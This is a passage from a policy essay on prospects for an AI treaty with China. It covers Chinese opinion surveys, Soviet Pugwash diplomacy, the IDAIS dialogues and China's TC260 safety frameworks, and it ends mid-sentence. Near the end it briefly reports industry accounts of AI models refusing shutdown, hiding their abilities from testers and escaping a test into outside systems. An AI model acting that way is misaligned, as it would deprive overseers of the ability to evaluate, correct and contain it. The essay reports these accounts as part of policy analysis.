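A serious accident inside China could change this. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. High-speed rail was a source of national pride, but the public was furious, especially when workers began burying one of the wrecked carriages. The government suspended approval of new railways and cut train speeds, and no Chinese train ran at 350 kilometers an hour again until 2017. So Beijing will slow down a prestigious technology when it visibly kills people. However, China was not racing the United States to build high-speed rail, and it went on to build the world's largest high-speed network.

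After an AI accident, Beijing would probably punish the company and tighten its own rules, neither of which needs a treaty. But the tighter rules could still make a treaty easier to reach. If China had already restricted its developers for domestic reasons, it would give up less by promising other countries to keep the restrictions. In Putnam's model, China's win-set would include stricter agreements than before.

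### What Chinese people say about AI

More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index cited in *Asterisk*. Surveys about slowing AI down or about extinction are rarer. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which educate many of China's future leaders.

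| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

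Chinese respondents overwhelmingly support regulation, but only a minority support a pause. Corvino and Li cite another Chinese survey with similar results, in which about 27% would pause systems more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model at the time, and 6% would pause all large models. In American polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% supported a pause. The answer on cooperation is the most useful for a treaty campaign, but people who agree that two countries should cooperate would not necessarily accept inspectors. In Lundgren and Tallberg's later and broader survey, Chinese respondents preferred national AI rules to international ones.

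The student survey is limited because it covered only two elite universities and predates the hacking incidents of 2026. The students also gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which may have made some of them careful in their answers. Corvino and Li note that the answers on regulation and cooperation match the government's position.

Zilan Qian argues in Asterisk that apparent optimism in such polls can be a fear of being left behind. In the late 1990s China closed or restructured much of its state industry, and more than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. Many also lost the housing, health care and schools that came with those jobs. Meanwhile, people in the booming south were getting rich. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the result as a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush toward each new opportunity because they think there won't be another.

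On this account, people in China take up AI because they fear being left behind. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands lined up outside technology companies to have OpenClaw, an AI agent, installed on their phones, even though the government had warned about its security. Qian also cites figures in which 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% expected it to replace jobs. People who call AI beneficial may mean that they have to keep up with it, much as an earlier generation felt it had to learn English.

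Qian argues persuasively that the polls' questions cannot separate excitement from resignation. But the essay relies on history and anecdotes, so it cannot show how common the fear is. The fear also might not help a campaign for a treaty. Qian thinks people concluded from the 1990s that nobody can stop a great change and everyone has to adapt to it, so a frightened worker signs up for a course. Chinese schools and officials apply a similar lesson to the whole country, with the slogan that those who fall behind get beaten. A worldwide halt would remove that danger, but only for people who trusted the Americans to stop too.

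People may also hide what they think. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.1, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody had to say so directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

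AI is much safer to discuss than the Party, so the distortion is probably smaller. Even if the students had exaggerated their support for regulation by 25 points, 60% would still want it. The bigger problem for campaigners is that the polls don't show how much Chinese people would risk for their views on AI.

### Pressure from abroad

If Chinese citizens cannot press their government openly, foreigners may be able to do it for them. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern. A group whose own government ignores or represses it contacts allies abroad, who persuade their governments or an international organization to put pressure on the group's government. Keck and Sikkink found that such campaigns work best when someone is causing clear physical harm to vulnerable people, and when the target government has money or a reputation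 to lose.

The 2008 Beijing Olympics gave foreign campaigners unusual leverage. China bought oil from Sudan and had protected Sudan's government at the United Nations during the mass killings in Darfur. In early 2007 activists began calling the Games the "Genocide Olympics". Within weeks China sent a senior diplomat to Darfur, and that June Sudan accepted a joint UN and African Union peacekeeping force. China had other reasons to want the crisis settled, but the threat to the Games probably helped. A year later, protesters angry about Tibet disrupted the Olympic torch relay in London and Paris. Many Chinese people were outraged, and some called for a boycott of the French supermarket chain Carrefour.

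A foreign campaign about AI would start from a weaker position. No Chinese movement is asking for help, and since 2017 foreign nonprofits in China have had to work under police supervision. Wang finds that China's proposals for global AI governance stress national sovereignty and contain little about groups outside government. The United States could use access to advanced chips as leverage, but Beijing already regards American chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. Threatening to tighten them might make a safety treaty look like part of the same policy.

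Foreign information has a better record than foreign demands. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine-particle pollution, which were often much worse than officials reported. Chinese citizens used the readings to demand honest figures, and in 2012 the city began to publish its own. The *Renwu* article drew on Chinese sociologists who had read American research on algorithms, and Sheehan found that almost all the early articles on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American work. A careful report on how a Chinese model failed a safety test might therefore do more good than a march outside a Chinese embassy, because Chinese journalists and officials could use the report as evidence in their own arguments.

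### Nationalism and concessions

Chinese public opinion could also make a treaty harder to reach. In a Carter Center and Emory University survey of 2,506 adults, conducted between late October and early January, 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's national security. If a new trade war broke out, 62% wanted China to retaliate even at a cost to its own economy, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war*. But most respondents expected the two countries to reach a fairly balanced agreement on tariffs. The researchers concluded that people were "ready to deal but not back down" and wanted the United States to treat China as an equal. A treaty that froze China in second place would be hard to present as a deal between equals.

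The Chinese government has a good deal of control over how nationalism affects its diplomacy. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss compared two crises with the United States. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing let students besiege American diplomatic buildings. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, Beijing prevented street protests, and the two sides settled the matter within weeks. Weiss argues that allowing protests against foreigners shows resolve because the government risks the crowd turning on it. King and colleagues also counted nationalist outrage among the events that could lead to collective action.

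This gives Chinese negotiators a partial answer to a problem Putnam identified, which is that a dictatorship has trouble convincing foreigners that domestic opposition limits what it can concede. If Beijing allowed angry demonstrations against AI inspectors, the Americans would have some reason to believe it could not concede much more. If it prevented them, the Americans could take that as a sign that it wanted a deal.

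Ordinary Chinese people also seem to accept restraint more readily than their reputation suggests. In survey experiments on territorial disputes, reported in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese respondents disapproved when their government explicitly threatened force and then did nothing. But respondents approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed, and they approved more of restraint when the government said it would lead to success later.

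Territorial disputes are different from AI, but the same may well be true of an AI treaty. Chinese leaders who had complained in general terms about American bullying could sign one and call it a victory for China's standing. Signing would be much harder if they had publicly sworn never to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese computing center. Foreign governments and campaigners who want inspections should therefore avoid pushing Beijing into a public refusal before talks begin.

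## Persuading a closed government through its own scientists: the Soviet record

Soviet leaders faced no competitive elections and suppressed independent protest, yet foreigners seem to have influenced some of their decisions about nuclear weapons. Most of these foreigners were scientists, who persuaded Soviet colleagues with access to the leadership. This is the best-documented attempt at elite persuasion between rival powers, so how well it worked matters to anyone who hopes to do something similar in Beijing.

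The scientists met mainly through the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957, two years after a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for an end to the arms race. The conferences were private Track II talks, although Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend.

### Why a strong state is hard to enter but quick to act

Evangelista (1995) argued in *The paradox of state strength* that the centralized Soviet system both hindered and helped these scientists. It gave outsiders very few points of access. In January 1960 the physicist Joseph Rotblat, a leader of Pugwash, wrote to propose a meeting in Geneva to help settle technical disputes in the official test-ban talks. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had to ask the Party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and the request went up to the Party Secretariat,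 which took it up seven weeks after Rotblat's letter.

But once an idea had convinced the Soviet leaders, hardly anyone below them could block it. Ideas were easier to block in the United States, where campaigners and their opponents had equally easy access to policymakers.

### How the argument against missile defense reached Moscow

The best-known example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defense sites each. A later agreement reduced this to one. By the early 1960s, some American scientists thought missile defenses were dangerous because they expected each side to respond to the other's defenses by building more warheads, the cheapest way to overwhelm them.

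They also thought defenses could turn a crisis into a war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 warheads and a defense that can stop 300. If one side strikes first and destroys 700 of the other's warheads, it can shoot down the remaining 300 and escape retaliation. Both sides then have a reason to strike first. Without defenses, the surviving 300 would get through, which should be enough to deter a first strike.

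Jack Ruina, an American engineer, urged Soviet scientists to accept a ban on missile defenses in 1964, the year Pugwash met at Udaipur in India. They were unconvinced. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and promising not to defend its cities seemed perverse. Soviet military planners still intended to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so an argument about removing the incentive to strike first was unfamiliar to them.

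The Americans continued the discussion in informal conversations and in a smaller group, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. The Ford Foundation began funding the group in 1963, according to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to its archive. Two Americans who met the head of the Soviet delegation before and after these conversations remembered him as much more sympathetic by the end of 1964. Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, two senior Soviet scientists, later helped persuade their government, according to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989).

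The two governments made less progress. In January 1967 President Johnson proposed talks on missile defense to Soviet prime minister Alexei Kosygin. Kosygin said publicly that such weapons were purely defensive and hinted that Moscow would discuss them only together with offensive missiles. In September the United States announced a limited defense of its own, intended mainly to stop a Chinese attack.

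That December seven Americans, including Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met Soviet scientists in Moscow for three days. American officials had spoken to members of the group beforehand. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records that almost all of the "Russian studies group" thought the most useful result would be to get the Soviets into official talks. The Soviet observers, who sat in the back row and did not speak, included a first deputy defense minister, an officer of the General Staff and a KGB colonel, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*.

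The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' minutes, *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), suggest that the Soviets had changed their minds less than the Americans remembered. Millionshchikov said that his side had rejected Ruina's proposal in 1964 without thinking it necessary to analyze it. He was pleased mainly because the Americans were now willing to discuss offensive missiles and defenses together. Aleksandr Shchukin, a general who helped oversee the weapons industry, still defended missile defense as perfectly moral. Millionshchikov also said he could not yet take the Americans' questions to his leaders, because they would examine him like a student and he would not know the answers. A KGB colonel was in the room, so Millionshchikov may have been more cautious than he would have been in private.

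Persuasion seems to have worked in both directions. In 1964 the Americans wanted to ban only missile defenses. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty together with the SALT I limits on offensive missiles, as the Soviets had wanted all along.

Official talks took almost two more years to begin. Soviet leaders delayed them by demanding settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East first, according to a State Department history. Vietnam had also taken up the whole second day of the scientists' Moscow meeting. In August 1968, the invasion of Czechoslovakia derailed a planned summit. When negotiations opened in November 1969, Kissinger was President Nixon's national security adviser and Shchukin was on the Soviet delegation. The two had already heard each other's arguments in the private talks, whatever effect those talks had on Soviet opinion.

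### Whether the scientists made the difference

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to argue that these networks sometimes played a crucial role by supplying a closed society with information and ideas. For the ABM Treaty, the evidence is circumstantial. Soviet Pugwash scientists had access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and to Kosygin, and the government began to use the Americans' strategic argument while those scientists were making it. But very little evidence survives of what they told Brezhnev.

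The leadership also had other reasons to sign, including its wish to improve relations with Washington through an arms control agreement. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) says that Moscow had a powerful motive to negotiate because competition over defenses threatened to worsen the race in long-range missiles. Soviet work on defenses had also gone badly. If Brezhnev's advisers had already concluded that no defense would work, they would have given up almost nothing by accepting the treaty, and could have done so without hearing anything about strategic stability.

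If Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology, their decision to give it up is much harder to explain unless the scientists' argument had persuaded them. The surviving evidence does not clearly indicate whether they still had such hopes. If it is equally likely that they did and that they didn't, the chance that the scientists were decisive is at most 50%. It is probably lower, because American officials made the same argument in the official talks and might have persuaded Soviet leaders themselves.

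Even a one-in-four chance of having secured a treaty between the superpowers would be an impressive result for a few conferences, though the treaty achieved less than its fame suggests. Neither country had been close to building a defense against a full-scale attack by the other, and the Soviet warhead stockpile continued to grow until the mid-1980s. The treaty's main benefit was probably that it made later negotiations between the two governments easier.

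Public pressure mattered on the American side. Residents of several cities protested against nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and in 1969 a revised version of the system survived only because a Senate vote to stop it was tied. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) writes that, across the wider record, popular activism encouraged restraint mainly in the United States, where scientists had to compete with other groups for officials' attention. In the Soviet Union, respect for scientists gave them privileged access to the leadership.

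### Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests

The contacts from the 1960s became useful again in 1983, when President Reagan announced SDI, his missile shield. Evgeny Velikhov, a laser expert and a vice president of the Soviet Academy, organized a committee of Soviet scientists. The committee wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, recalling that American physicists had once convinced their Soviet colleagues that missile defense was futile and asking whether they had changed their minds. The Americans had not, and the two groups began to visit each other. Frank von Hippel, who chaired the American federation at the time, recounts the exchange in *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013).

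Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power three months later. On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who led an international physicians' movement against nuclear war, had been urging a halt to tests since 1984. His Soviet partner in that movement, Evgenii Chazov, was a doctor to the Soviet leadership.

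Reagan refused to join the halt in nuclear testing. His officials argued that the Soviets had stopped only after equipping themselves with a new generation of warheads, and that nobody could verify a halt. Velikhov proposed that private groups do the checking. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, suggested that American and Soviet scientists jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. The seismologists chose instruments that recorded high-frequency vibrations, to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. They arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*).

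The project greatly weakened the argument that verification was impossible. In August the House of Representatives voted to suspend all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not agree to anything similar for another six years. The United States continued testing, and the Soviet halt ended in February 1987.

The two countries' responses fit Evangelista's theory well. Velikhov needed to convince very few people, and foreign seismologists were working near a secret test site about two months after Cochran's proposal. In Washington, senior officials disliked the project, but lower-ranking officials handled most of the paperwork and approved exports of sensitive equipment without much trouble. Supporters of a test ban could reach Congress easily but did not change American policy until 1992.

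Gorbachev, however, was unusually willing to listen. He wanted to end the arms race, and his country's economy was ailing. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) attribute the Soviet retreat from the Cold War largely to such material pressures. Evangelista also thinks the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 probably influenced his decision to extend the halt. The scientists may have done more to shape his policy, especially its openness to foreign inspection, than to make him want to end the arms race.

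The Soviets had accepted the American scientists' case against missile defense, perhaps too firmly. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, notes that the two governments had switched sides since 1964, with Moscow now defending the ABM Treaty against Washington. He blames this dispute for the failure of Gorbachev's first two summits with Reagan. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists had argued that the Soviets did not need to settle SDI before cutting missiles, because Americans would lose interest in SDI once both sides began the cuts.

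When Gorbachev dropped his condition on SDI in February 1987, he credited world public opinion. But his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had recommended the change in a memo, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov had argued publicly that SDI would fail on its own. Stone's argument had been available for almost two years by then.

### What happened when the Soviet system opened

After 1989 the Soviet Union had contested elections, an active legislature and a much freer press. Foreign scientists could meet almost anyone, but the policies they favored became harder to carry out. Military officers and weapons designers could now campaign openly against restraint, and American and Soviet supporters of missile defense could also cooperate. In November 1990 one American advocate cited a Soviet military journal as evidence that Moscow was coming to accept strategic defenses.

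Mass protest, however, began to influence the Soviet government. A popular movement in Kazakhstan opposed the nuclear test site there, and in 1990 the government agreed to close it. The military carried out the last Soviet test that October, on an Arctic island, despite local objections. The Kazakh protests had no effect on American testing, and Velikhov joked about flying 100,000 Kazakhs to Washington to demonstrate at the White House.

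Evangelista's rule also has at least one important exception. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a senior Soviet nuclear official that his country could dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power over 20 years. Outsiders could still influence a weakened state, at least when their proposal brought in money it badly needed.

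Conversely, Evangelista notes that if a government becomes more centralized, outsiders should find it harder to gain access but achieve more if they do.

### How well the usual claims for Track II talks hold up

Supporters of Track II talks usually make six claims for them. The ABM case supports some much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence from the ABM case |
|---|---|
| Talks produce new policy ideas | None. American scientists had already developed the argument |
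| Talks change participants' minds | Strong, though the 1967 minutes suggest slower change than the Americans remembered |
| Participants would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak. A few Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading American work and thinking for themselves |
| Participants pass ideas on, and governments act on them | Weak. The scientists had access, but little record of their advice survives |
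| Talks share information and build trust, so each government expects the other to keep its word | Strong for trust among scientists, but none for information exchange between governments or greater official trust |
| Talks lead to solutions that both sides accept | Weak. The treaty improved relations but had a small direct effect on the arms race |

The lack of information exchange is striking because the Americans tried hard to encourage it. In Moscow in 1967 they described their own forces and repeatedly asked what various Soviet weapons were for, but got few answers. The lack of new ideas matters less, because a good argument that already exists still has to reach people who can use it. Neff's proposal also suggests that such meetings can sometimes launch a new idea.

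Much of the evidence comes from people who took part, and they had reasons to remember their work as important. At the 1967 meeting, the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that governments had not implemented a single Pugwash proposal. A September 1972 draft report among Millionshchikov's papers credited Pugwash with a part in six treaties, including the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which had been in force for four years when Vinogradov complained.

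Recollections also differ on facts. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, Rotblat called Millionshchikov a very powerful figure but dated his death to 1982, nine years too late. According to von Hippel's 2013 article, the Politburo objected to the seismic project, and Velikhov told Gorbachev that the Americans had already arrived. According to the 2026 article, Velikhov sought government approval before he signed the agreement. Both accounts could be true, since one part of the government may have approved the project before the Politburo discussed it. The 2013 account gives Velikhov a bolder role.

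Reviewers can have a stake too. In *Unarmed Forces*, a favorable review of Evangelista's book, Herbert Abrams (2001) called Gorbachev's proposals at least partly the result of activists' work. Abrams had helped found the physicians' movement that the book discusses.

A larger problem is that people study Pugwash because it seems to have succeeded. Suppose that one dialogue in 40 helps to produce a major agreement, and that each costs $2 million. Each success would then cost $80 million on average, but a funder who looked only at the successful dialogue would put the cost at $2 million. Even $80 million might be worth spending if the agreement prevented a war, but nobody has a reliable figure for the success rate. At least one statistical study has linked Track II talks to better outcomes in negotiations, but governments are more likely to allow such talks when they already want a deal, so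 the link may be weak evidence that the talks helped.

Evangelista's research partly avoids this problem because it also covers issues and periods in which Soviet policy did not become more moderate. But it cannot show whether the same methods would work in another country, and Evangelista is cautious about China. The Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s, which made restraint attractive, while China's has been growing relative to America's. The superpowers were also roughly equal in nuclear strength when they cooperated. Finally, Soviet scientists had few other contacts with Americans, which made Pugwash meetings special, while another academic conference with Chinese colleagues may not be.

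### The biological weapons program

According to Millionshchikov's papers, Pugwash also played a part in the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, a month before the ABM Treaty, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that the government set up soon after signing. The program as a whole employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. One of its chief promoters, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, helped persuade Brezhnev's government that the new science of genetic engineering could produce better weapons. He became a vice president of the Soviet Academy, as Millionshchikov was and Velikhov later would be. Scientists' privileged access to Soviet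 leaders was therefore just as useful to those who wanted an arms race.

Contact with Western experts did not expose the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the Biological Weapons Convention, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986 and found their explanation plausible. He was able to lead a team to Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the team established that the anthrax had come from the laboratory.

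The ABM Treaty fared better largely because each side could watch the other from space. American satellites found a large radar that the Soviets had built near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Velikhov arranged for members of Congress to visit in 1987, and Moscow later admitted the violation and began to tear the radar down. Biological weapons needed only laboratories and fermentation tanks, which look much like those of a vaccine factory. Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, had told the Moscow meeting in 1967 that biological and chemical weapons were "not inspectable", and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet program mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989.

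## Reaching Chinese decision makers on AI through expert dialogue

Western scientists who hope to influence Chinese AI policy have an easier start than Jack Ruina had in 1964, when the Soviet scientists he met found his argument perverse. Several of China's most senior computer scientists already say publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, so foreigners don't have to persuade them of the danger. It is much less clear whether these scientists can influence China's leaders, and whether meeting foreigners helps them do it.

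### Who meets, and who pays

The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), private conferences much like Pugwash. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing started them in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao is the only person in China with a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu.

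Participants usually talk for a few days and then sign a joint statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarizes the first four statements, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

| Dialogue | What the statement asks for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
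| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its creators, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research into verifying both |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design |
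| London, 2026 | Joint efforts by states to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Venice statement suggested that countries could enforce global standards by making access to their markets conditional on compliance, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The London statement addressed an easier subject, predicting that within a year groups with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states have now. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals to have those abilities, so their experts can discuss this threat more comfortably than a halt to either country's training runs.

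The signatories include people from the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun, and a researcher from Anthropic. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. Nobody on the first four lists of signatories gives a military post.

A small nonprofit, the Safe AI Forum, organizes the dialogues. It began inside FAR.AI, a research group, and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Packard Foundation, an American charity, gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to its grant record *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Local partners co-host the dialogues. In Shanghai, these were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads.

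Universities and think tanks also hold their own talks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, runs a center at Tsinghua that has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. Xue Lan, who leads another Tsinghua institute, holds international conferences on AI governance. In April 2026, Xue and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joined a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua University described it as a rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars. Because the panel was also on YouTube, it was partly a campaign event for American voters.

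### From a conference to the leadership

Professors are among the main channels for policy ideas in China, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Xue advises the State Council, which approves China's draft treaties. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work.

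For example, a Tsinghua professor might sign a statement and later put one of its points into a memo for the State Council, or into a text that a standards committee is drafting. If a senior official likes the point, it might appear in a speech by Xi, and every ministry would then repeat it.

IDAIS reports that the foreign scientists met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, and that the officials, whom it does not name, expressed enthusiasm for the Beijing statement. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang says that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as references for policy and regulation. Zhang helped found the dialogues, so he is describing the success of his own project.

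The Shanghai statement also reached ordinary Chinese readers through Huanqiu, a mainstream news site, where *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (Gu, 2025) reported its warning about AI escaping human control. Chinese media can evidently discuss the danger when eminent scientists raise it at an approved event.

The later steps are harder to see. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the Tsinghua group may be influencing the leadership. But the professor who lectured at the session, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, signed none of the first four IDAIS statements.

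Some of the language also predates the dialogues. In 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, a government advisory body that Xue chaired called for AI to always remain under human control. Xue may well have had influence in Beijing, but he did not need foreign scientists to give him this idea.

### A safety institute without a laboratory

Foreign influence is easier to trace in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at a summit that China attended. In June 2024, at a conference in Beijing, several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute after hearing the American physicist Max Tegmark speak. The next month, in a major decision, the Party called for a system to supervise AI safety.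 Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute.

CnAISDA launched in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Singer and colleagues see its creation as a victory for a small group that had warned for years about catastrophic risks. They name Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as the notable figures who built it, although Fu does not appear on its website.

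The state's role in CnAISDA is unclear. Fu says that it has government support, and the Carnegie study finds this credible but cannot establish which ministry provides it. CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Another member, an industrial research center under the industry ministry, also serves the arms industry and has little background in AI. It may have been included to argue for AI development against the safety researchers.

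As of mid-2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own, and it did not test models. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but the Chinese name reverses the order.

The document it presented in Paris has a similar discrepancy. The English version calls on governments and scientists to set early warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls on them to give early warning of such systems but does not mention thresholds. The difference may be due to loose translation, but thresholds are commitments that others can check, and they appear only in the version for foreign readers.

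### Catastrophic risk in official language

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, collected the most encouraging Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The collection opens with a speech Xi gave in Shanghai in July 2026, in which he said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against reckless competition between countries, and in 2023 China's UN ambassador compared AI to a runaway horse.

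These quotations are useful evidence that senior officials will discuss the danger, but MIRI selected them to support a case. Every entry in the July list that mentions extinction or existential risk comes from an academic or someone in CnAISDA's circle, and none from a serving official. No official on the list proposes a halt. MIRI originally introduced Xi's remarks by saying he had warned that AI could escape human control, but it removed that description in October. The description was a fair inference from his words, but it made him sound more alarmed than he did in the speech.

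The AI Safety Governance Framework is a better guide to official thinking. The standards committee TC260 has published it every September since 2024, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. Version 1.0 warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Six months earlier, the Beijing dialogue had proposed a ban on systems that copy themselves or seek power. This is the closest match between an IDAIS statement and a Chinese government text, but AI safety researchers around the world were using the same terms, so the drafters could have found them elsewhere.

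Version 2.0 of TC260's framework added remedies, recommending human control at critical stages, emergency shutoffs, and keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) concluded that the framework's main audience was domestic. TC260 published it during a domestic cybersecurity week, when it could have waited a few days for the UN General Assembly, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. They weighed this against the official English translation and references to global governance, which suggested a diplomatic purpose.

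TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, warning that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement and might outrun human control. It cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test and into real outside systems. The last example resembles incidents that American companies disclosed that summer, so published evidence from abroad seems to have reached the drafters within weeks, whether or not a conference helped.

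TC260 also calls innovation the first priority and lists foreign export controls among the security risks to AI. The framework's passage on human control repeats much of Xi's July speech almost word for word, so the two are only partly independent signs of concern.

Other analysts see self-interest in this activity. Lim (2026) thinks Beijing wants an equal role in setting international standards (*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). One major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

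But concern about AI can be both self-interested and sincere. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. A government that controls dissent so tightly that it detains people for holding up blank paper has its own reasons to dislike that prospect.

### Telling influence from agreeable words

Speeches are weak evidence that Beijing takes catastrophic risk seriously, because a government that wanted only international standing would probably give them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two motives are equally likely, and that a serious government would give such speeches with 95% probability and the other kind with 80%. Hearing one should then raise the chance that Beijing is serious from 50% to 54%.

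Costly actions are better evidence. Suppose a serious government had a 40% chance of adopting a binding rule against catastrophic risks by now, and the other kind 5%. Such a rule would raise the figure from 50% to 89%, while its absence would lower it to 39%. Four tests of this kind seem the most useful:

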